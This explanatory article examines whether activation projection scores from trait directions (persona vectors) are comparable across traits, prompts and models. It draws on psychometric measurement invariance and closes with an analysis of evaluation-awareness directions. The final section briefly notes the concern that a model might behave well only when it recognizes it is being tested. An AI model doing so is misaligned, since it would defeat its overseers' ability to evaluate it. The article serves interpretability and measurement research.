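# Can activation projection scores be compared across traits, prompts and models?

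## What is an activation projection score?

An activation projection score is a number computed from a language model's internal state. Researchers use it to measure how strongly the model shows a trait such as empathy, altruism or sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right). They first find a direction in the model's internal space that represents the trait. The score is how far the model's state extends along that direction. Chen and colleagues described the usual method in 2025, under the name "persona vectors", and many later papers follow it with small changes.

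The score takes little compute, can be available before the model starts its reply, and is a single number, so people compare it across traits (such as empathy and sycophancy), prompts and models. It is harder to determine whether these comparisons are meaningful than to compute the score. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has long had the same problem with human questionnaires, where two people can get the same total for different reasons.

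### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

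"Activation" here means that vector for one token at one layer. A 200-token reply from a 30-layer model therefore yields 6,000 activations, and anyone who wants one score per reply has to pick among them or average them.

The individual entries mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's matrices to match would change all the entries but leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. That is one reason researchers look for directions, which can mix thousands of entries, and hope that a trait lines up with one of these directions.

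### Building a trait direction

Computing an activation projection score starts with contrast prompts, which are pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that call for opposite behavior. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes the whole procedure for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. For empathy, one prompt told the model to show deep understanding and compassion, and the other told it to be detached and dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant. Another language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five such pairs per trait, along with 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Combining the ten prompts with the 40 questions gave 400 responses.

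A model instructed to be cold does not always respond coldly, so Karny and colleagues filtered the responses. They had a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. This rating is the judge score. They kept responses to the empathetic prompts that scored above 50 and responses to the cold prompts that scored below 50. Other groups also have the judge rate coherence, including Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, built directions from partially trained versions of a model and describes the filter as crucial for the earliest versions, which still had a weak grasp of language.

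Sometimes the filter has nothing to work on. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, went through 53 traits in two open models, and one of the two, gpt-oss-20b, produced no positive examples at all once the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. With one side of the contrast empty there is no direction and so no score, which is a different result from a low score. (They eventually borrowed a direction from a fine-tuned variant of the same model.)

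For every response that survives, researchers average the activations over the response's tokens, one layer at a time. Then they average over all the trait-showing responses, average over all the trait-suppressing ones, and subtract:

v = mean(h+) − mean(h−)

Here h+ and h− are the averaged activations of the two kinds of response, and v is the trait direction. Subtracting one average from the other cancels what they have in common, which is a great deal. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ran 948 social situations under four persona conditions and compared the activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The same situation under two different personas scored about 0.99, which the paper attributes to the content of the situation. But the same persona in two different situations scored almost as high, so much of what these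 vectors share may depend on neither the situation nor the persona. In either case, the trait is a small shift compared with what the activations share.

Subtraction keeps every other systematic difference between the two sets. If the compassionate responses are also longer, v reflects length as well as compassion.

Some researchers compare a trait with an average instead of its opposite. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. Their "sad" direction therefore represents sadness relative to emotion in general. Subtracting the average activations for cheerful prompts from those for sad prompts would give a different vector that could also be called "sad".

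### Choosing a layer and a token

The subtraction gives one direction per layer, so researchers have to choose which layer to use. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway up the model for all traits, while Sofroniew and colleagues mostly use one about two-thirds of the way up. Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five intensities, and looked for the layer where projection scores best followed the intended intensity, on average across traits. Layer 20 was best on average but worked much less well for hallucination, where the intended intensity accounted for only 34 percent of the variance in scores, compared with between 73 and 90 percent for empathy, formality and three other traits.

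The choice of token varies just as much. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) averages activations over the whole response. Sofroniew and colleagues often read activations at the colon just before the assistant's reply. Karny and colleagues read them at the last token of the system prompt, before any user message, although they compute their direction from averages over responses. The intensity test suggests this works tolerably for most of their traits, but readers can't tell from a score alone which token was used.

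### Taking the projection

With a direction v and a new activation h, the score is

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot product h · v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by ‖v‖, the length of v, means the score doesn't depend on how long v is.

In a toy model with three numbers per activation, two empathetic responses have average activations of (4, 6, 9) and (6, 4, 11), and two cold ones have (1, 2, 12) and (3, 0, 8). The means of the two pairs are (5, 5, 10) and (2, 1, 10). Their difference is v = (3, 4, 0), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. If a new prompt produces the activation (4, 3, 11), its score is (4×3 + 3×4 + 11×0) / 5 = 24/5 = 4.8.

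A score of 4.8 does not by itself show whether the new prompt produced a lot of empathy. On this direction, the mean of the empathetic responses scores 7 and the mean of the cold ones scores 2, so the new prompt is slightly past the midpoint. The cold responses do not score zero, so a score of zero does not mean the absence of empathy. The activation (8, 0, 30) is far from (4, 3, 11) but also scores exactly 4.8, because the part of an activation at right angles to v does not affect the score.

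Projection scores also have no natural unit. Some researchers, such as Sun and Zhang, skip the division and would report 24 for the same activation. *Representation Without Control* (2026) projects activations from one layer of a Gemma model and reports an average gap of about 417 between two kinds of prompt. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a gap of 0.043 in sadness readings, also between two kinds of prompt. These numbers don't show that the first effect is larger, because the models, the layers and quite possibly the scaling differ.

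### Reading a score and steering with it

The same direction has a second use. Instead of measuring how far an activation extends along v, researchers can push it further along while the model is generating text. This is steering:

h′ = h + α · v/‖v‖

The coefficient α sets the strength of steering, and a negative α pushes away from the trait. In the toy model, α = 5 turns (4, 3, 11) into (7, 7, 11) and raises the score from 4.8 to 9.8. Steering always changes the score at the steered layer by exactly α, so that change can't show whether steering affected the model's behavior. Evidence of that has to come from what the model then writes or does.

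Steering coefficients also reflect how much activations differ in size. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers with directions of length one and uses coefficients of 2,000 on a Gemma model and 200 on a Qwen model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the scale of the residual stream changed substantially even during a single model's training, so they multiply the coefficient by the typical activation length to keep it comparable.

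Sun and Zhang studied both reading and steering with an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5-7B. They had the model play simple money games and recorded the projection score, a judge score for the written answer, and the model's actual choice. Instructions to be altruistic raised both the judge score and the projection score. Instructions to be selfish left both scores about where they were with no instruction. They suggest that the model may be selfish by default, or that selfishness may not be simply the opposite of altruism. If the second explanation is right, it is unclear what the lower half of the scale measures.

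Steering changed the model's choices. In a game where the model divides $100 with a passive partner, the average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55 at a coefficient of 3. But the judge's ratings did not always match the model's choices. In a game about making amends, strong steering tripled the judge's altruism rating but raised the payment by only half. With a forgiveness direction, choices in several games became *less* forgiving as the coefficient rose, while the judge still gave high ratings to careful talk of rebuilding trust. The judge also selects the responses used to compute the direction, so a projection score may likewise track how a response sounds more closely than what it does.

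Projection scores and judge scores do not always agree. Anthropic compared the two on Claude Mythos Preview's answers to 450 questions about its own circumstances and found correlations between 0.18 and 0.46, depending on the emotional dimension. Part of the disagreement came from answers that described an emotion without expressing it, which had high projection scores and low judge scores. It is unclear which score is wrong in those cases.

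Successful steering along a direction does not prove that the direction is a good measuring instrument. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a graded family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction separates invented names from real ones without error, yet steering along it barely affects the model's behavior. Detection and control do sometimes go together. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their "blissful" readings predicted which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, and that steering with "blissful" made the steered activities more popular. This is good evidence that the direction matters to the model's output, but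 it does not establish whether a reading of 4 indicates twice as much as a reading of 2, or the same amount as a 4 on some other direction.

### Four claims that rest on these scores

A dot product measures how far one activation extends along one direction. Researchers generally want to conclude more than that, and each conclusion below requires a further assumption. Psychometricians study such assumptions under the name of measurement invariance.

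The weakest claim a comparison of projection scores can make is that a trait has changed within one model. For instance, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) follows a projection turn by turn through a conversation to track the model's drift from its usual persona. The model, layer and direction all stay the same, which avoids many problems, but the comparison still assumes that nothing else that changes in the conversation shifts activations along v. In the toy model, if a change of subject added 5 to the first entry of the activation, the empathy score would rise by 3 with no change in empathy.

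Another common claim is that one prompt evokes more of a trait than another. Sofroniew and colleagues used a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion readings shifted, and because the wording was otherwise the same, little besides the meaning of the dose could explain the shift. Most comparisons are less controlled. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview's sadness reading was 0.043 lower on questions about its own circumstances than on messages from distressed users, with plain factual questions as the zero point. Interpreting this as less sadness assumes that the direction responds to sadness equally in both kinds of text and that no other difference between the texts affects the reading. Such differences can matter. Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter system prompts got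 scores of greater magnitude than longer ones with equivalent content.

Comparing a model's scores on two traits requires more assumptions, because each trait has its own direction, prompts, zero point and spread. Karny and colleagues found that the scale of the raw scores varied so much between traits that they rescaled the scores before showing them together in a chatbot display. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) use projections to score models from 0 to 100 on each of the Big Five personality traits. Qwen-2.5-7B gets about 84 for openness and 43 for extraversion, but this makes it more open than extraverted only if a point of openness is equivalent to a point of extraversion. Ma, Zhang and Weng also warn that trait directions can be correlated, so that a shift in one trait changes the score for another.

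Another claim is that one model has more of a trait than another. In the same results, Llama-3-8B scores about 94 for openness, ten points above Qwen. Each model has its own direction, built from its own responses in its own activation space, so the difference is meaningful only if the two directions represent the same trait and the two scales match. Ma and colleagues show that rewording the prompts changes their scores little, by less than one point for openness in either model. This repeatability is useful, but it does not make the scores comparable across models, just as two thermometers can each give consistent readings while one uses Celsius and the other Fahrenheit. Repeatability is not guaranteed either, since Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a related score, used to compare models of different sizes, depends heavily on the wording of the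 contrast prompts.

In earlier Claude models, emotion readings on questions about the model's own circumstances were similar to those on user distress. Claude Mythos Preview's readings on questions about its circumstances were clearly less sad than its readings on user distress. The newer model may represent its situation less negatively, or it may represent distressed users more negatively, which would change only the baseline for the comparison. Anthropic added a set of prompts with demanding tasks to distinguish these explanations, and concluded that the first was more likely.

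## What must hold before two scores can be compared?

To compare two projection scores, a researcher would have to know how the score depends on the trait in each model, or under each kind of prompt. Nobody knows this the way we know how Fahrenheit and Celsius each relate to temperature, which is what lets us convert between them. Psychometricians have a similar problem because they cannot observe a person's empathy directly, and they have worked out in some detail which comparisons rest on which assumptions.

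### Meredith's definition

The usual starting point is a definition in Meredith (1993), *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, which Meredith credits to Mellenbergh. A score X is measurement invariant across groups if

F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait)

Here F is the probability distribution of the score, and the vertical bar means "given". Among people with the same level of the trait, knowing someone's group does not help predict their score.

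The groups can still differ in the trait itself. Nurses may be more empathetic than accountants, and if so they should score higher on an empathy questionnaire. But an equally empathetic nurse and accountant should have the same chance of getting each score. If nurses have learned which answers sound caring and choose them more often than equally empathetic accountants do, the questionnaire is not invariant.

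Projection scores describe prompts or responses instead of people. The groups are whatever a researcher wants to compare, such as two models, two kinds of prompt, or the early and late turns of a conversation. Invariance between Llama and Qwen would mean that equally empathetic responses from the two models have the same average score and the same spread of scores.

Invariance is always relative to a particular grouping. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not when researchers also divide each sex by age. Similarly, a projection score could work the same way in two models on requests for advice but differently on questions about code.

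### Intercepts and loadings

Nobody observes the trait, so nobody can check the definition directly. Researchers usually assume a simple relation between the trait and the score, the linear factor model:

y = τ + λθ + ε

In this equation, θ is the level of the trait, and y is an indicator of it, such as the answer to one questionnaire item or one projection score. The intercept τ is the expected score when the trait is zero. The loading λ is how much the score rises per unit of the trait. The residual ε covers everything else that affects the score and averages zero.

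A projection score has this form if the trait moves activations in a straight line. Suppose that an activation is h = m + θd + e, where m is the typical activation with the trait at zero, d is the shift that one unit of the trait adds, and e is the rest. If the trait direction v has length one, the score is

h · v = m · v + (d · v)θ + e · v

The intercept is m · v and the loading is d · v. The intercept therefore changes when something moves activations along v without changing the trait, as the change of subject does in the toy model. The loading changes if the same amount of the trait moves activations further, or in a direction less aligned with v.

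Suppose, for example, that scores follow y = θ in model A and y = 0.5 + θ in model B, where θ is the trait level and the residual is ignored. A score of 1.5 then corresponds to a trait level of 1.5 in A but only 1.0 in B. Changes in score are still comparable. If a new instruction raises both scores by one point, it has raised the trait by one unit in both models.

If B follows y = 0.5 + 2θ instead, changes are not comparable either, because each point of score in B represents half a unit of the trait.

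| | Trait level at a score of 1.5 | Trait level at a score of 2.5 | Rise in trait per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, y = θ | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Model B, y = 0.5 + θ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Model B, y = 0.5 + 2θ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Scores can even rank two responses in the wrong order. With the steeper equation, a response from B with a trait level of 0.6 scores 1.7, while a response from A with a trait level of 1.6 scores 1.6.

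In real data the equations are unknown. If we have only one score from each model, a difference between the scores could come from the trait, the intercept or the loading, and we can't tell which. Psychometricians narrow this down by using several indicators of the same trait. If one indicator doesn't fit the pattern of the others in only one group, its intercept or loading probably differs in that group.

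### Four levels of invariance

Full invariance is a lot to ask for, so psychometricians distinguish four levels of it. Each level adds a condition and supports more comparisons.

Configural invariance is the least demanding condition. It requires the same indicators to go with the same traits in every group, but intercepts and loadings can differ. Researchers who test for it can compare structure. They might find that it fails because indicators of warmth and patience belong to a single trait in one model and to two separate traits in another. Even when it holds, it isn't enough for them to compare how much of a trait each group has.

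Metric invariance adds equal loadings. A one-unit difference in the trait then produces the same difference in scores everywhere, so researchers can compare changes and how strongly the trait is associated with something else, such as a model's choices. Model B has metric invariance with model A when its equation is y = 0.5 + θ.

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Researchers can then compare group means, because any difference between the average scores has to come from the trait. (Meredith's term is strong factorial invariance.) Unequal intercepts seem to distort these comparisons more than unequal loadings do. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* simulated scales in which one or two items had different intercepts or loadings across groups. The unequal intercepts substantially changed the difference between group averages, while the unequal loadings had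 only small effects. A likely reason is that an intercept difference enters the average in full, whereas a loading difference is multiplied by the group's average trait level, which is often close to zero on the scales researchers use. Unequal loadings may have larger effects on projection scores, since strong system prompts and steering can push a model's trait level far from zero.

Strict invariance also requires equal residual variance, so that observed scores have the same margin of error in every group. Meredith wanted this level for hiring and admissions. Suppose two applicants both have a trait level of 1 and the cutoff is a score of 2. If the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one applicant's group and 1 in the other's, their chances of passing are about 2 percent and 16 percent. Similarly, a monitor that flags every response above some projection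 score would flag the noisier of two equally sycophantic models more often.

Psychometricians disagree about which level is necessary. Wu, Li and Zumbo call strict invariance a necessary condition for comparing constructs across groups, while Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, describes the general view as being that scalar invariance is enough in practice. Sočan also shows that neither level settles what users of individual scores usually want to know. Under invariance, equal trait levels lead to equal expected scores. But someone who has only the scores needs the reverse, that equal scores indicate equal expected trait levels. Because scores contain error, the best estimate of the trait lies somewhere between what the score suggests and the average of the group:

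expected trait = (1 − ω) × group mean + ω × C

C is the trait level that the score would indicate if it contained no error, and ω (McDonald's omega) is the share of score variance that comes from the trait. If ω is 0.8 and C is 1, the expected trait level is 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0 and 0.9 in a group with a mean of 0.5.

The gap is usually small when ω is high. Sočan reanalyzed how people with higher and lower education answered a resilience questionnaire scored from 0 to 40. The groups differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation only among people who scored 12 or less. For projection scores of single responses, the gap would depend on how noisy those scores are.

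### Differential item functioning

Researchers who use item response theory, a family of models for how the chance of each answer depends on the trait, call the same problem differential item functioning (DIF). An item has DIF if people from different groups with the same level of the trait tend to answer it differently. A difference between the groups' answers is not enough to show DIF, since the groups may differ in the trait. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used both approaches to test whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable.

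DIF is uniform if the difference between matched respondents is the same at every level of the trait. In the linear model, this means the intercepts differ but the loadings are equal. For example, model B with y = 0.5 + θ scores half a point higher than A whether the trait is weak or strong.

DIF is non-uniform if the difference depends on the level of the trait, which means that the loadings differ. If A's scores follow y = θ and B's follow y = 0.5 + 2θ, B's score exceeds A's by 0.5 + θ. The gap is 1.5 points at a trait level of 1 and zero at −0.5, and below that A's score is higher. Subtracting a constant from B's scores cannot remove this gap, though it would remove a uniform difference of 0.5.

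Meredith argues that item bias probably comes from characteristics that affect people's answers but are unrelated to the test's purpose. In his data, 86 women and 71 men took 12 cognitive tests. A model with three underlying abilities fitted fully only when he let men's and women's scores on some tests differ by more than their abilities implied. One of these tests measured general information, and he attributed the difference there to the men's better education.

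Trait directions are prone to this kind of bias. If an empathy direction also reflects length, a model that writes longer replies may score higher than an equally empathetic model that writes short ones. Length has the same role here that education had in Meredith's data.

### Reliability is a different property

A reliable score gives consistent results: repeat the measurement, or swap in similar items, and the result hardly changes. It is tempting to treat this as evidence that scores are comparable, but reliability describes how scores vary within a group, and invariance concerns how they relate to the trait across groups. For a scale made of several items, the formula for omega is

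ω = φ(Σλ)² / (φ(Σλ)² + Σψ)

where φ is the variance of the trait, Σλ is the sum of the loadings and Σψ is the sum of the residual variances. The intercepts do not appear in it. Adding five points to every score in one group would make comparisons with other groups useless and leave ω exactly as it was.

In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) analyzed questions about trust from the European Social Survey, which had 546,954 respondents in 39 countries over 11 rounds. Three questions measured trust in other people and three measured trust in political institutions. Overall reliability was above 0.76 for social trust and above 0.80 for political trust in every round, which most researchers would consider good, but scalar invariance across countries still failed.

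A high reliability coefficient can come from a model's habit of giving similar answers rather than from the trait being measured. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. Many questionnaires contain items with opposite meanings, such as being talkative and being quiet. People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other, and their answers to the two kinds had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. In the models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81, because the models tended to give similar answers whatever the item meant. This habit produced excellent reliability coefficients of 0.85 to 0.96 when all the items pointed the same way, but reliability fell toward zero or below it when a questionnaire balanced both kinds.

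The stability that Ma and colleagues found when they reworded their prompts also concerns reliability. Generalizability theory divides the variance in scores among sources such as prompts and occasions. It describes consistency more fully, but it doesn't establish invariance either.

### Invariance does not give two traits a common unit

The discussion so far covers comparing one trait across several groups. Invariance does not make scores on two different traits comparable within one group.

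The factor model has no natural unit for θ. If a researcher multiplies every trait level by 10 and divides the loading by 10, the product λθ stays the same and the model predicts the same scores, so the data can't show which scale to use. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, for instance by giving the trait a mean of zero and a variance of one in a reference group. If invariance holds, they can use that scale for the same trait in other groups, but they must fix the scale of a second trait separately.

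Even if Ma and colleagues' openness and extraversion scores were both perfectly invariant between Llama and Qwen, we could not use them to tell whether Qwen is more open than extraverted. Rulers and bathroom scales work the same way for French and Japanese people, so we can use them to compare the two populations' heights and weights, but not to compare a person's height with their weight.

### How strict should the requirement be?

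Scalar invariance often fails in comparisons of many countries, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that non-invariance is "an overstated problem with misconceived causes". Their main example was an index of emancipative values, which measures how much people value things like autonomy, equality and having a voice.

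Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert's case in *Against the Mainstream* (2023) is partly statistical. They maintain that failed invariance tests are an arithmetic artifact of answer scales with fixed ends. If nearly everyone in a country picks the top answers, the answers can't vary much, so the items correlate weakly and invariance fails, even if people in every country understand the questions the same way. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that this argument ignores existing factor models for ordered answer categories. The dispute mostly doesn't apply to raw projection scores, which have no fixed ends, but it could matter for judge scores, which stop at 0 and 100.

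Welzel also cares more about what a measure predicts than about how well its items agree with each other. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he objected that scholars who demand "internal coherence" disqualify measures with strong "external linkages" to the things they ought to correlate with. Projection scores have some support by that standard, because Sofroniew and colleagues' "blissful" readings predicted which activities a model preferred.

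Meuleman and colleagues regard this as circular. To check that a measure relates to other variables as it should across countries, researchers have to compare its values across countries, which already assumes that the values are comparable. Bias can also create the very correlations that researchers take as evidence against it. The supplement to Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values* has a simulated example in which country-level measurement bias adds to the correlations between attitudes. This could happen if people in some countries tend to agree with any statement put to them, which raises their averages on two unrelated attitudes and makes the attitudes seem correlated across countries.

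Researchers also disagree about what a score is. In the factor model, the indicators are effects of the trait. But some measures are just totals. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, where a survey can add up units of beer and wine even if people who drink more of one don't drink more of the other. Welzel and colleagues think of values this way, but Meuleman and colleagues say they don't give sufficient theoretical grounds for it. A researcher could likewise define "empathy" as whatever the dot product gives. The score then couldn't misrepresent a hidden trait, but a higher score would no longer support any conclusion about empathy in the ordinary sense, which is the kind of conclusion researchers want to draw in most papers on trait directions.

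Welzel and colleagues also argue that averaging over thousands of people removes most measurement error. Averaging does reduce random error but, as Bratt notes, not systematic error, and a different intercept is systematic. If model B follows y = 0.5 + θ, averaging its scores over a million prompts gives a more precise average that still includes the extra half point.

To see how much the dispute matters in practice, Bratt compared simple country averages of the trust questions with scores from a factor analysis that allowed for some non-invariance. Across countries, the two correlated at 0.98 or higher in every round, so the choice between them made little difference when describing which countries are more trusting. But for political trust in Belgium over time the correlation was only 0.79, and the simple averages generally made the results look more certain than they were. Bratt recommends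 simple averages for describing countries and warns against relying on them for individuals. The high correlations are less reassuring than they look, because both scores come from the same answers, and anything that shifts all the answers in a country would affect both.

Something like that happened in the tenth round, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nine of 31 countries let people fill in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. In those countries, reported trust fell well below its level in the rounds before and after, probably because people give more socially desirable answers to an interviewer. The scores were no longer comparable with those of the other countries. Bratt's invariance test missed this, and found fewer problems in the tenth round than in the ninth or eleventh:

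| Share of intercepts and loadings that differed between countries | Round 9 | Round 10 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social trust | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Political trust | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

The factor model suggests why. A change that lowers every item in proportion to its loading has the same effect on the scores as a drop in the trait, so no analysis of those items can tell the two apart. This is a serious concern for projection scores. Researchers could build five empathy directions from five sets of contrast prompts and treat them as five indicators, but if a long system prompt shifts activations along all five, the result will look like a change in empathy. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the set of indicators, such as knowing that the interviewers stayed home.

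The dispute over how strict invariance requirements should be now extends to language models. Didenko and colleagues had 20 models choose between two defensible actions in 225 short scenarios, and scored each model by how often it chose the action at one end of a value scale. Scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale when the role, topic, language or sampling temperature changed, but the models' ranking was much more stable. They conclude that the benchmark is useful for ranking. They also note that Welzel rejects strict invariance requirements, while Sokolov found that the human index behind their benchmark isn't invariant across countries either.

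Models can keep the same ranking even when their scores are biased. In the scenarios where Didenko and colleagues could identify which action counted toward the score, it was the second of the two options 91.5 percent of the time, and the main run always presented the options in the same order. They had found no substantial effect of order in a pilot study, but its details were not recorded. They acknowledge that a slight preference for second options would raise a model's score by a constant amount. The model would also keep its high rank across roles, topics and languages, because the preference would be present in all of them.

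How strict the requirements should be therefore depends on the claim. If a researcher uses a projection score to predict what one model will do next, the score needs to predict well, which the researcher can test. But a claim that one model is more empathetic than another is about θ. That claim can be false because the models' intercepts differ, even if the score predicts behavior well within each model.

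### Human tests given to language models

Researchers have given language models many human personality and intelligence tests. In *Position*, first posted in 2025, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that the results don't mean what they appear to. They point out that psychologists calibrated these tests on particular populations, and they compare using the tests on a language model without checking invariance to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

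Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with one item from a Big Five personality questionnaire, in which people rate whether they are someone who "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". The item is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, and its loadings on the other four traits were all below 0.3. They then gave the whole questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times and treated the runs as 100 people. The loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, about the same as the loading on neuroticism (0.24). These loadings are standardized, so squaring a loading gives the share of the variance in answers that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explains 36 percent of the variance in people and about 6 percent in GPT-4.

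Sühr and colleagues consider two explanations. The item may measure open-mindedness less well in GPT-4, or GPT-4's answers may not follow the five-trait model at all. Either way, they argue, the item can't be used to measure GPT-4's personality.

The demonstration is weaker than the argument. One hundred runs of a single model probably differ much less in open-mindedness than 470 people do, if they differ at all, and Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the questionnaire's items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. Standardized loadings fall when the trait varies less, even if λ and the residual variance stay the same. A trait variance about one-eighth as large would be enough to lower the item's loading from 0.60 to 0.25. Metric invariance concerns λ itself, so this drop doesn't prove that invariance fails. Lower trait variance is a less likely explanation for the change in the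 item's loading on conscientiousness, which was 0.04 in people and −0.21 in GPT-4, although estimates from 100 runs are rough. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. They add that earlier experiments, which created more variety by assigning the model different personas, didn't find invariance either.

Similar average scores are poor evidence of a shared trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages on the Big Five lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. A model that gives the same answer to every item also ends up near the middle, because half the items are scored in reverse, so it would look like an average person without having any personality.

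Sühr and colleagues also doubt comparisons between models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model further on law would raise its overall score, but it would be odd to say that the model had become more intelligent in general. They conclude that we cannot assume invariance between differently trained models. They don't object to using benchmarks to rank models, as long as nobody treats the ranking as a measurement of intelligence.

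Some of this criticism doesn't apply to trait directions, because researchers build them from a model's own activations instead of using a questionnaire calibrated on people. The point about training still applies, though. If a company trains its model to open every reply with a sympathetic sentence, the model's empathy projection may well go up even if its advice is no more considerate than before.

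## Does the direction measure the trait or the prompts that built it?

Two researchers who set out to measure the same trait will rarely write the same contrast prompts. If the choice of prompts hardly affects the scores, they can ignore it. If it affects them a lot, a score describes the prompts as well as the model, and two models can differ on it for reasons that have nothing to do with the trait. Noël tested this in August 2026 on evaluation awareness, which is whether a model distinguishes being tested from being used. (Researchers worry that a model could behave well only when it recognizes a test.)

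### Two studies that disagree

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models score higher. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured 11 models and did not find this pattern. Scores fell with size in the Gemma 2 family, while in the Qwen 2.5 family they rose up to 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 billion and then partly recovered.

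Both studies build a direction by subtracting average activations, but they report how well it separates two groups of test items rather than average projection scores. They project the activations of 400 items, half labeled as evaluation and half as ordinary use, onto the direction. They then compute the AUROC, the probability that a random item from one half scores higher than a random item from the other, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 when the separation is perfect. They do this at every layer and keep the best value. Noël uses the distance from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.7 becomes a score of 0.2.

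This score would stay the same if every projection in a model doubled or rose by five points, so it avoids some of the problems that affect average projection scores. But it depends on the test items and on the search for the best layer. Noël's numbers therefore don't carry over directly to average projections, even though the direction is built the same way.

### Thirty-six directions for one concept

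Noël wrote six evaluation framings, which describe the task as a test such as a benchmark or certification, and six deployment framings, which describe it as ordinary use such as a private chat or a production API call. Each pairing of an evaluation framing with a deployment framing gives one direction, so there are 36 per model. The task text was identical to the byte across framings, so any difference between the directions had to come from the framings.

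The main analysis covers four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows their scores on three of the 36 directions. All three directions use the same evaluation framing, a trial that an oversight team is monitoring.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
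| Production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Evaluation awareness appears to grow with model size under the agent framing and to shrink under the private chat, although the shrinking trend comes almost entirely from the smallest model. Across all 36 directions, the correlation with size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

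Correlations over four points swing widely by chance, so the range alone proves little. Noël therefore split the test items into random halves and computed each direction's slope separately on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after the usual correction for using half the items. So the slopes don't come from the luck of the item draw, and a framing pair that gives a rising trend tends to do so again on new items. (Both halves use the same four models, so the check doesn't show that the trend would hold in other models of those sizes.)

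The correlations had a similar spread in two further families, from −0.622 to +0.999 over six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 over four sizes of OLMo-2. In every family, most correlations were positive (83 percent in OLMo-2), but someone who picks a single pair of framings still has between a one-in-six and a two-in-five chance of getting the less common sign.

Different framing pairs also produce different directions. In ten models from four families, two directions built from the same framing pair but different halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different framing pairs had an average similarity of about 0.375, an angle of 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the framings share something. But if activations varied equally in all directions, scores on two such directions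 would correlate at only 0.375, which is low for two measures of the same thing.

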